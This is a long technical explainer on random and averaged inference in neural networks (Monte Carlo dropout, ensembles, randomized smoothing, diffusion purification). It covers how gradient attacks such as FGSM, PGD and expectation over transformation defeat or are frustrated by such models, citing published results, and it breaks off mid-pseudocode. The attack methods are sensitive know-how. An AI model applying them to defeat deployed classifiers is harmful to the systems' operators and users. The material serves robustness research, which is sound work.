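# Random and averaged inference in neural networks, and how it complicates gradient-based attacks and robustness evaluation

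## Neural networks that predict at random or by averaging

Most neural networks always give the same output for the same input. In random inference, the network draws new random numbers for each forward pass (one run of the input through its layers), so its output for a given input follows a probability distribution. Averaged inference combines several outputs into one prediction. These outputs may come from repeated random passes through a single network or from several separately trained networks. People use both methods to raise accuracy and to estimate how much to trust a prediction.

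Both methods also affect security testing. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a network misclassify it, and testers usually find such changes by following the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input. If the output is random, the gradient is random too, and some ways of combining outputs leave no gradient to follow. An attack may then fail even though a harmful change exists, and the tester may mistake the failure for robustness.

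### Scores, losses and the input gradient

A classifier with $k$ classes maps an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, to $k$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_k$, its scores. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

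A loss measures how wrong the output is, given the true class $y$. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in training, is $-\log p_y(x)$, which is 0.41 in the example if the first class is the true one. The margin loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class, $\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y$. It is $-1$ in the example and is positive exactly when the classifier errs. As the network becomes certain of the right answer, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores shrinks towards zero, while that of the margin loss does not.

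An attacker raises the loss by changing the input $x$, without altering the weights that training adjusted to lower that loss. The *input gradient* $\nabla_x L$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, gives the direction in which to change each pixel. Backpropagation computes it as efficiently as it computes the gradients for training.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

An *adversarial example* is an input altered within a small allowed budget so that the model misclassifies it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, expressed the budget as a condition $D(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$ on the distance between the original and the altered input. For images, $D$ is commonly a norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$; under the $\ell_2$ norm the limit applies to the Euclidean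 length of the whole change. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

As Carlini and colleagues noted, finding the exact maximum is usually infeasible, so evaluators approximate it with whatever attack they have. A poor attack therefore gives too high a figure for *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

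The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

The attack moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. If the score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The change per pixel stays the same as images get larger, but the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 0.05$, the shift is almost 4. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable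 in the same way. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the attack raised the error rate to 99.9% for a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. They also reported, in 2014, that neither training with dropout nor averaging several models made networks much less vulnerable.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

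$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\right)$$

If a step leaves the allowed region, the projection $\Pi$ returns the point to it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The method is called descent because it descends the negative loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started it from many random points inside the budget, up to 100,000 for a single image, and found that the runs ended at different places with nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This agreement between runs makes PGD useful for measuring robustness, but they found it on networks that compute fixed functions,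 where the gradient at every step belongs to the same function that later classifies the result.

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, so they assume *white-box* access, meaning that the attacker knows the model and its weights. A *black-box* attacker sees only the outputs, which may be the full list of probabilities or just the predicted class. Carlini and colleagues recommended white-box tests because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse isn't true.

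### Dropout, in training and at prediction time

The most common source of randomness in the networks discussed here began as a training method. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, wanted to prevent overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training data that do not recur elsewhere. For each training example they switched off a random selection of units. If $h$ is the vector of outputs of a layer, the next layer receives

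$$\tilde{h}_j = r_j h_j, \qquad r_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

where $r_j$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. The vector of zeros and ones is the dropout mask. A network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ such thinned networks, all sharing one set of weights, and training visits a tiny fraction of them. To predict, Srivastava and colleagues switched dropout off and multiplied the weights leaving each unit by $q$, so that the next layer received what it had received on average during training. One ordinary pass thus stands in for the average over all thinned networks. The result is a fixed function, and an attacker can treat it like any other.

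In the original papers, $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, while in much later work it is the probability of dropping one. The benchmark of *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses $p = 0.5$ in the later sense, though the two conventions agree at that value.

*Monte Carlo dropout* keeps the masks on at prediction time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed running the same input through the network $S$ times, each time with a new mask, and averaging. Write $\theta_s$ for the random values drawn in pass $s$. For a network that predicts a single number $\hat{y}$, the prediction and its variance are

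$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \hat{y}(x,\theta_s), \qquad \text{Var}(x) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \hat{y}(x,\theta_s)^2 - \mu(x)^2$$

The term $\tau^{-1}$ is a constant for noise in the data, and the rest is the ordinary sample variance of the passes. A classifier averages softmax outputs instead,

$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{softmax}(z(x,\theta_s))$$

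and the spread of the single passes around $\bar{p}$ serves as the measure of uncertainty. Suppose that five passes give the true class of a two-class problem the probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. The average is 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.23. The averaged prediction is right, although one of the five passes, taken alone, would have been wrong.

Running more passes gives a better estimate of the spread between passes but does not reduce it, because the spread is a property of the network at that input. More passes do reduce the random error of the average, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$. With a standard deviation of 0.23 per pass, an average over 100 passes still varies by about 0.023 from one query to the next. The *probly* benchmark uses 100 passes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for two-class problems, used 200, and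 using 50 or 500 made no significant difference to its results. Those figures are for ordinary inputs, and the same number of passes may not be enough for computing an attack.

### Bayesian networks and deep ensembles

Gal and Ghahramani justified the procedure as approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights in place of one set of values. Given training data $\mathcal{D}$, it predicts by averaging over that distribution:

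$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta) \, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \, d\theta$$

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the correct distribution in the limit, is in practice confined to models with a few hundred thousand parameters. Larger models rely on approximations that need less computation. Monte Carlo dropout is among the crudest and most popular of these, partly because engineers can use it in a network that someone else has already trained with dropout. The quality of the approximation matters little to an attacker, since all these methods end by sampling weights, running the network and averaging the outputs.

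A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks, with no randomness at prediction time because each network is a fixed function once trained. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks (five by default) on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and random data order, and averaged their probabilities. In their experiments, the uncertainty estimates matched or beat those of Monte Carlo dropout.

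### Four ways of answering a query

An operator can use these components to build a system that answers queries in four ways. An ensemble can average or vote, so ensembles have two rows below, the second of which covers voting.

| Way of answering | Same query twice | Small change to the input |
|---|---|---|
| One random pass | Answers differ | Smooth for a given mask, but each query has a new mask |
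| Average of $S$ random passes | Answers differ a little, less as $S$ grows | Smooth for given masks, with a little noise between queries |
| Fixed ensemble, averaged scores | Same answer | Smooth |
| Fixed ensemble, majority vote | Same answer | No change at all, then a jump |
| Randomized ensemble (one member, drawn at random) | Up to as many answers as members | Smooth within a member, with a jump when the member changes |

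"Smooth" here means that the probabilities are continuous in the input and have a derivative almost everywhere. With random passes, this holds only while the masks stay the same. If someone changes the input slightly and queries again, both the new input and the new masks affect the output, and the masks can easily account for most of the difference. If the operator instead draws $S$ masks once and reuses them for every query, the noise disappears and the network becomes a fixed ensemble of $S$ thinned networks.

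Choosing a class is a discontinuous step in every classifier. A single network or an averaging ensemble takes this step last, so a white-box attacker can differentiate the scores that come before it. In a majority vote, each member chooses a class before the system counts the votes. Suppose five members vote three to two. A small change to the input may shift the probabilities in all five without changing any vote, so the derivative of the count is zero. The answer flips once a change moves one of the three majority members across its boundary to the other class.

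*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of the input (100 in the original design), classifies each copy and takes the majority. As with any vote, the answer changes abruptly as the input changes. It can also differ between identical queries, especially when the vote is close. Lucas and colleagues removed the variation between identical queries by resetting the random number generator to the same seed before every prediction.

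A randomized ensemble and a fixed ensemble built from the same members have the same expected output, but they can give different answers. Suppose three members assign the true class of a two-class problem the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.63, so the fixed ensemble is always right. The randomized ensemble is wrong whenever it draws the third member, which happens in one query out of three on average.

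### Why people run networks this way

Averaging tends to improve accuracy, as researchers knew from ensembles long before deep learning. The stronger motive for random passes is to estimate uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani warned against reading a softmax output as the model's confidence, since a network may assign a probability close to 1 to an input unlike anything in its training data. With a usable estimate of uncertainty, a system can refer doubtful cases to a person. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), a research system for clinical decision support, averages softmax outputs over dropout masks and passes the result to a stage that can abstain from answering. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) applies the method to detecting faked political images. It compares a pass without dropout, one random pass and an average of many,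 to separate the effect of randomness on the reliability of the probabilities from the effect of averaging.

Neither of these purposes involves attackers, but other designers added randomness as a defence. They reasoned that an attacker cannot target a network whose behaviour keeps changing, and Lucas and colleagues wrote largely to dispute that reasoning.

### What the attacker knows about the randomness

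White-box access needs a more exact definition when the model is random. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the defence and the distribution of the randomness, but not the random values the model will draw when it classifies the attacked input. With Monte Carlo dropout, the attacker knows the dropout rate and can sample any number of masks on their own copy of the network, but can't predict the masks used for the real query. With a randomized ensemble, the attacker has every member and knows the probability of each being selected, but not which one will be selected.

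Security researchers normally distrust defences that depend on a secret, but Carlini and colleagues accepted randomness because the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for each query meets both conditions. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, since an attacker who knows the correct output can subtract it from the observed one to recover the vector. A fixed seed also fails once an attacker has learned it and can reproduce every draw.

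An attack on a random model therefore involves two sets of random draws. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) uses $\mathcal{A}$ for the *attack samples*, from which the attacker computes the perturbation $\delta^{\mathcal{A}}$, and $\mathcal{I}$ for the *inference samples*, which the model draws afterwards to classify $x + \delta^{\mathcal{A}}$. A fixed ensemble has no such distinction, so the attacker can attack the exact function that will classify the input. With a random model, he has to find a perturbation that works for draws he has not seen. The common approach is to attack the expected output or loss, estimated from many draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). Even a good perturbation may fool the model under some inference samples and fail under others. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial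 Samples* (2018) points out that such a model therefore has no meaningful set of adversarial examples, only inputs that succeed with some probability.

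## How random passes change the input gradient

How much an attacker loses because the attack samples differ from the inference samples depends on how much the input gradient varies between draws.

Däubener and Fischer define a stochastic classifier as a function $f(x, \Theta)$ of the input and a random vector $\Theta$, with one output $f_c$ for each class. In Monte Carlo dropout, $\Theta$ consists of the dropout masks. The prediction is the expected output $\mathbb{E}_\Theta[f(x,\Theta)]$, which is a fixed function of $x$. The operator can usually only estimate it. The Monte Carlo estimate $f^{\mathcal{I}}(x)$ is the average output over the inference samples $\mathcal{I}$, and $f^{\mathcal{A}}(x)$ is the same average over the attack samples $\mathcal{A}$.

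The estimate is a different function for every set of draws, so its outputs, input gradient and decision boundary (the surface on which two classes tie for the highest output) are all random. The attacker follows the gradient of $f^{\mathcal{A}}$ towards the boundary of $f^{\mathcal{A}}$. The boundary of $f^{\mathcal{I}}$ lies somewhere else, so the perturbation may stop short of it or even lead away from it.

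The calculations below use the difference between the outputs of two fixed classes because the gradient of an averaged difference is the average of the gradients, which is not true for the cross-entropy.

### Dropout in a linear model

Consider a score that is a weighted sum of $d$ inputs, with dropout applied to the inputs:

$$z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{m_i w_i x_i}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of dropping an input, and $m_i$ is 0 if the mask drops input $i$ and 1 otherwise. Dividing by $1-p$ keeps the expected score at $\sum_i w_i x_i$. The derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $m_i w_i/(1-p)$, which has mean $w_i$ and variance $w_i^2\,p/(1-p)$. Averaging the derivative over $K$ independent passes keeps the mean and divides the variance by $K$.

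Suppose that all the weights are equal and $d$ is large. The averaged gradient $\bar{g}_K$ then has a squared length of about $\|w\|^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{(1-p)K}\right)$, and its inner product with the true mean gradient $w$ is about $\|w\|^2$. The cosine of the angle between the two is therefore

$$\cos(\bar{g}_K, w) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{p}{(1-p)K}}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ this gives a cosine of 0.71 with one pass, 0.95 with ten and 0.995 with a hundred. The one-pass value also follows from counting inputs. A mask removes about half of them, so the gradient is $2w_i$ for the inputs that remain and zero for the others, and its cosine with $w$ is about $\sqrt{1/2}$. With 784 inputs, chance variation in the number that remain moves the cosine only between about 0.68 and 0.73.

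Two independent passes agree less with each other than either does with the mean. Each mask keeps half the inputs, and the two have only a quarter in common, so the cosine between their gradients is 0.5, an angle of 60°. With $K$ attack passes, $S$ inference passes and $v = p/(1-p)$, the general formula is

$$\cos(\bar{g}_K, \bar{g}_S) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+v/K)(1+v/S)}}$$

| Attack passes | Cosine with one inference pass | Cosine with the average of 100 inference passes | Cosine with the true mean gradient |
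|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 0.995 | 1 |

Under an $\ell_2$ budget, an attacker who moves a distance $\varepsilon$ along $\bar{g}_K$ shifts the expected score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$ times the cosine in the last column. One pass gives 71% of the largest possible shift, and ten passes give 95%. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker needs only the sign of each derivative. A single pass leaves half the pixels unmoved, but with ten passes the chance that every mask drops a given pixel is 1 in 1,024, and any pixel kept in at least one pass has the right sign. Real networks are harder to attack in this respect because dropping hidden units can reverse the sign of a pixel's derivative. When the mask acts several layers away from the input, $v$ also can't be calculated from the dropout rate alone.

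### When a perturbation works on new draws

Däubener and Fischer ask when the inference network still classifies $x + \delta^{\mathcal{A}}$ correctly, given that it classified $x$ correctly. For linear outputs the answer is exact. Let $M_c$ be the inference network's margin over class $c$, that is, its output for the true class minus its output for $c$. Write $\alpha_c$ for the angle between the attack direction $\delta^{\mathcal{A}}$ and the direction in which this margin falls fastest. After the attack, the margin is

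$$M_c(x) - \|\nabla M_c(x)\|\,\|\delta^{\mathcal{A}}\|\cos\alpha_c$$

The attack fails if this stays positive for every wrong class, which means that the perturbation is shorter than the smallest of the distances

$$\tilde{r}_c = \frac{M_c(x)}{\|\nabla M_c(x)\|\cos\alpha_c}$$

If the cosine is zero or negative, the distance is infinite, since no movement in that direction brings class $c$ closer to winning.

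The distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the slope in the attack direction. With a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, an attack aligned with the gradient needs a perturbation of length 0.5. If the cosine between the attack direction and the gradient is 0.5, as between two single dropout passes, the attack needs a perturbation of length 1. A large margin and a short gradient also protect an ordinary network, but the angle between the gradients of the attack samples and the inference samples arises only in random models.

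The linear formula gives no guarantee for neural networks, because they are not linear. For networks whose gradients change at a bounded rate $L$, Däubener and Fischer proved a weaker version. It adds $\frac{L}{2}\|\delta^{\mathcal{A}}\|_2$ to the denominator and guarantees that an attack fails if the perturbation is shorter than the resulting distance. They tested both versions on a Bayesian network trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. Their upper bound on $L$ was 20, which was so loose that the guarantee covered almost no images as the perturbation budget grew. The linear formula predicted the measured robust accuracy well for small perturbations.

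### Four conclusions about sampling

The condition explains why an attack gets stronger when it uses more samples. Averaging over more samples reduces the noise in the attack direction, which shrinks the angle, so a shorter perturbation is enough. Each column of the table shows this effect from top to bottom.

It also explains why the cosine stays below 1 even with unlimited attack samples. The attacker can learn the mean gradient exactly, but the gradient of the inference network still contains noise from its own random draws. In the linear example, the cosine against a single dropout pass never exceeds 0.71.

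One might then expect a model to become easier to attack as it averages more inference samples, since this raises the cosine as well. Däubener and Fischer found that robustness stays the same, because averaging also shortens the inference gradient. Noise adds length to a gradient, and averaging removes it. The condition contains the product of length and cosine, and since the two sets of draws are independent, the expected value of that product is

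$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla M_c\|\cos\alpha_c\right] = \left\langle \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{I}}\left[-\nabla M_c\right],\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\left[\frac{\delta^{\mathcal{A}}}{\|\delta^{\mathcal{A}}\|}\right]\right\rangle$$

The first factor on the right comes from the mean gradient, which does not depend on how many inference samples the model averages. In the dropout example, the gradient of one inference pass has length $\sqrt{2}\,\|w\|$ and a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$ with $w$. The product of the two is $\|w\|$, the same as for the averaged network.

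Finally, a model should be harder to attack if its gradients vary more from draw to draw and if their mean is shorter, because both widen the angle. This part rests on a conjecture, because Däubener and Fischer could not derive the distribution of the angle in general. They instead simulated pairs of random 1,000-dimensional Gaussian vectors, and the average angle behaved as they expected.

The fact that the cosine cannot reach 1 has limited meaning for security, because the expected product is the same for every number of inference samples. It is also the same in the limit, where the random model becomes a deterministic network. To first order, then, an attacker with unlimited attack samples moves the expected margin of the random model as far as that of the deterministic average. The amount by which the cosine falls short of 1 measures the gap to a more powerful attacker, one who knows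 the inference draws in advance. In the dropout example, this attacker would shift the score 41% further if a single pass decides the class, but only 0.5% further if the model averages 100 passes. With a single pass, noise in the score can keep an input correctly classified after the attack has pushed it just across the boundary, but it can also cause an error on an input that the attack has left just short of it.

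### What the experiments on dropout networks found

Däubener and Fischer tested the argument in 2022 on two wide residual networks, a common design for image classifiers, with dropout rates of 0.3 and 0.6. The networks classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack took one gradient step, computed from 100 random passes, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, changes each value by about 0.005.

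With 100 inference samples, the attack reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 42.8% for the network with the lower dropout rate and from 93.7% to 47.0% for the other. With a single inference sample, accuracy under attack was 42.6% and 47.2%, and these differences are within the variation between repeated runs. The prediction about inference samples therefore held for these networks. On FashionMNIST, more inference samples raised accuracy under attack from 44.7% to 48.0% for one model, an infinite mixture, which is a network with random weights trained by maximum likelihood. However, its accuracy on unaltered images rose by twice as much, so its single passes were worse classifiers even without an attack.

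The four-point lead of the network with more dropout is weaker evidence for the angle argument. Däubener and Fischer measured smaller cosines for this network, but its mean gradient was also shorter (0.060 against 0.071), which would protect a deterministic network too. The two networks also had different weights because they were trained with different dropout rates. The explanation depends on the standard deviation of the gradient, which they report as 0.0000 for both networks. The experiment therefore shows that more dropout went together with more robustness, but it doesn't separate the effect of the angle from the effects of gradient length and different weights.

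The infinite mixture has a similar problem. It looked more robust than a Bayesian network of the same architecture, but both produced very confident softmax outputs, for which the cross-entropy has almost no gradient. An attack on the averaged scores before the softmax did more damage to the infinite mixture than the original attack, but no more damage to the Bayesian network. Some of the infinite mixture's apparent robustness therefore came from vanishing gradients.

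A one-step attack is also a weak test. In the supplement, Däubener and Fischer ran PGD with 100 steps under the same kind of $\ell_2$ budget and drew new samples at every step, so even an attack with one sample per step used 100 different masks. Overall accuracy was lower than under the one-step attack. More samples per step still strengthened the attack, and the network with dropout of 0.6 remained more accurate than the one with 0.3. These results, which appear only as curves, support the ordering of the two networks but mean that 42.8% and 47.0% overstate the networks' robustness. Däubener and Fischer compared different numbers of inference samples only under the one-step attack.

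Däubener and Fischer also took a CIFAR-100 network that others had trained on adversarial examples and made its last layer random. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, raising the number of attack samples from 1 to 5 to 10 lowered robust accuracy from 48.0% to 45.0% to 43.9%, while the average cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.26 to 0.27. Part of the gap between 0.27 and 1 comes from the attack itself, because an $\ell_\infty$ attack moves every pixel by the same amount, so its direction differs from the gradient even in a deterministic network. If the entries of the gradient follow a normal distribution, the cosine between the gradient and its signs is 0.80.

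### When the attacker knows the inference draws

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) measured the effect of the mismatch directly by giving the attacker the random numbers used at inference. Diffusion-based purification is a defence that adds random noise to an image and then removes it step by step with a generative model, which is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation as well. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. In the version the paper studied most closely, adding and removing the noise both use fresh random numbers, and the system runs only once for each query.

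In a test on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, PGD attacks used 20 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 47.27% when the attacker had to average over ten random draws at each step. It fell only to 45.41% when the attacker knew the noise added in the first stage, but to 35.25% when the attacker knew the noise used in the removal stage. When the attacker knew both, it fell to 16.80%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 16.80% as the robustness that diffusion models retain once the randomness is controlled.

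The size of the drop fits the linear example, in which knowing the draws helps most when the prediction comes from a single pass. Liu and colleagues also found that using more attack samples brings the attack direction closer to the one computed from the known draws, with diminishing returns. In another test, they fixed 128 sets of noise, told the attacker all of them, and averaged the gradient over them. The resulting perturbation raised the loss much less than one computed for the exact noise in use, which means no single direction was very effective against all the draws.

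If the operator draws fresh random numbers and keeps them secret, 47.27% is still the relevant figure, provided that the attack was strong enough. It was slightly too weak, since using 200 steps with 20 draws each lowered the figure to 41.02%. The large gap between the informed and the uninformed attacker also does not carry over to Monte Carlo dropout with 100 averaged passes, because averaging leaves little noise for the informed attacker to know about. Liu and colleagues make a related distinction when they compare purification with randomized smoothing. They argue that noise alone need not flatten the loss around an input, but that averaging over many noise samples may.

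A year earlier, Lucas and colleagues had instead concluded that most of the protection in DiffPure, a purification system of the same family, came from the denoising. When they fixed the noise to one seed, DiffPure kept a robust accuracy of 67%, compared with 88% for the random version. Their attack was probably too weak to support the conclusion about denoising, because Liu and colleagues reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 55.96% using exact gradients through every denoising step. The two groups may have used different test settings, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

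### Scattered gradients as a defence

If a wide angle frustrates the attacker, a designer can try to widen it on purpose. Lee, Kim and Lee (2021), in *GradDiv*, started from the expected increase in loss when the attacker takes a step of size $\alpha$ in a direction $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x+\alpha g) - \ell(x)\right] = \alpha\,\bar{g}^{\top} g + O(\alpha^2)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of one random pass and $\bar{g}$ its mean gradient. For small steps, the best direction is therefore the mean gradient itself, which is what EOT estimates. To see how much a wrong direction costs, Lee and colleagues rotated the true gradient by a fixed angle at every step of a PGD attack. The increase in loss fell roughly like the cosine of the angle, and accuracy recovered as the angle approached 90°.

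Lee and colleagues measured how closely the gradients align by scaling each one to length one and taking the length of their average. This length is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. For the linear dropout example it is 0.71. To first order, the increase in loss from a one-step attack is at most proportional to this length, so they added a penalty on aligned gradients to a Bayesian network's training, which already used adversarial examples. On one MNIST image of a handwritten digit, the length fell from 0.64 to 0.15, so the average cosine between two single-pass gradients fell from about 0.4 to almost zero. The increase in loss under attack shrank by about 75%.

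The gain from the penalty depended on the dataset. On MNIST with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.36, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 25.8% to 63.3% against PGD with 20 attack samples per step. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and 10 samples per step, robust accuracy rose only from 43.4% to 45.9%. The MNIST figure was higher, at 68.3%, when the attack used 5 samples per step, but Lee and colleagues saw no significant change beyond 20.

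Other designers had noticed the link between noisy gradients and failed attacks before there was a theory for it. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that a higher dropout rate at prediction time spread out the attacker's gradients and lowered the success rate. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports a strong correlation between the variance of the input gradient and the effectiveness of random defences. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes a training penalty that made a network's outputs respond to the input in more varied ways, and Däubener and Fischer count its success among the results that the angle explains. The method's designers, however, suspected that it was partly hiding the gradients, because on MNIST without adversarial training, black-box attacks did more damage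 than the better-informed white-box attacks.

When higher gradient variance coincides with more failed attacks, the variance may be protecting the model, or the attacks may have used too few samples to average it out. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. For defences that randomly change the input image, it measured the variance of the gradients, their average cosine with the mean gradient, and the share of pixels on which a single gradient has the same sign as the mean. All three depended on the attack as well as the model. Attacks with a better loss function produced less scattered gradients against the same defence and succeeded more often.

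## Averaging the predictions or averaging the losses

Expectation over transformation (EOT) refers to two attacks that both average over many random draws but weight the passes differently. The difference matters most when the network already misclassifies the input on some passes but still classifies it correctly on others.

### From physical objects to random networks

EOT began as a way to make physical objects that fool image classifiers. An adversarial image often stops working after someone prints and photographs it, because the angle, the lighting and the camera noise change the pixels that reach the classifier. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treated these changes as a random function $t$ with a known distribution $T$. They then searched for an input $x'$ that the classifier would assign to a chosen wrong class $c$ under most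 draws of $t$:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(c \mid t(x'))\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

The second term replaces a fixed budget. It penalises the distance $d$ between the altered and the original object as they would appear in the classifier's input, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

For a three-dimensional object, $x$ is the surface texture and $t$ renders the object in a random pose. In a given pose, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. The attack averaged the loss over 40 poses at each step and reused up to 80% of them in the next, since new poses took a lot of computation. The group then 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting texture and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong class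 in 16 and a turtle in 2. A baseball with a texture designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

A random network presents the same problem, with the dropout mask in place of the pose. In their 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues therefore applied EOT to defences that randomize the input or the network. The attack follows the gradient of the expected output, using the identity

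$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[f(x,\theta)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\nabla_x f(x,\theta)\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K} \nabla_x f(x,\theta_s)$$

The gradient and expectation can be exchanged if the distribution of $\theta$ does not depend on $x$ and the output changes at a bounded rate as $x$ changes. Monte Carlo dropout normally meets both conditions. A network that reports only a class does not meet the second condition. The gradient of each pass is zero almost everywhere, even though the expected share of votes for each class may vary smoothly with the input.

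Stochastic activation pruning, a defence similar to dropout, fails the first condition because it drops units with probabilities that depend on their activations, and therefore on the input. The averaged gradient leaves out this dependence, but Athalye and colleagues still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ by averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a numerical fault in the backward pass.

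The attacker should also draw new random values at each step. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had attacked it with a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and accuracy remained at 32.8%. They thought an attack over many more patterns would be computationally impossible. According to the 2018 paper, their attack had overfitted to the fixed patterns. EOT with fresh patterns reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

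Averaging over more draws does not smooth a loss that is itself jagged. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) points out that EOT gives a better estimate of the gradient at $x$ but no information about the gradient at a nearby point $x + \delta$.

### Two targets under one name

Let $p_s$ be the probability that pass $s$ assigns to the true class. With cross-entropy, an attacker can average either before or after taking the logarithm:

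$$L_{\text{loss of the mean}} = -\log\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s\right), \qquad L_{\text{mean of the losses}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \log p_s$$

The 2017 attack on physical objects averages log-probabilities, so it optimizes the mean of the losses. The 2018 version averages outputs. If those outputs are probabilities, lowering the average for the true class is equivalent to raising the loss of the averaged prediction, because the logarithm is an increasing function.

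Later papers differ in the same way. Feng and colleagues define EOT as an attack on the loss of the expected prediction. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers*, define it as an average of loss gradients, although their network averages its predictions. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a random defence, likewise describes EOT as estimating the gradient of the expected loss. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* derives its attack under the stated approximation that the expectation and the loss can be swapped, which makes the two targets the same. *Stochastic Security* (2020) uses a third version, which averages the scores before the softmax. Two results labelled "PGD with EOT" may therefore come from different attacks.

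In code, the two main versions differ by one line:

```
given: input x, true class y, budget ε, step size α
x' = a random point within ε of x
repeat for each attack step:
    draw K new sets of random values θ_1, ..., θ_K
    for each θ_s:
        p_s = probability of class y at x', using θ_s
    either  L = −log((p_1 + ... + p_K) / K)        # loss of the mean
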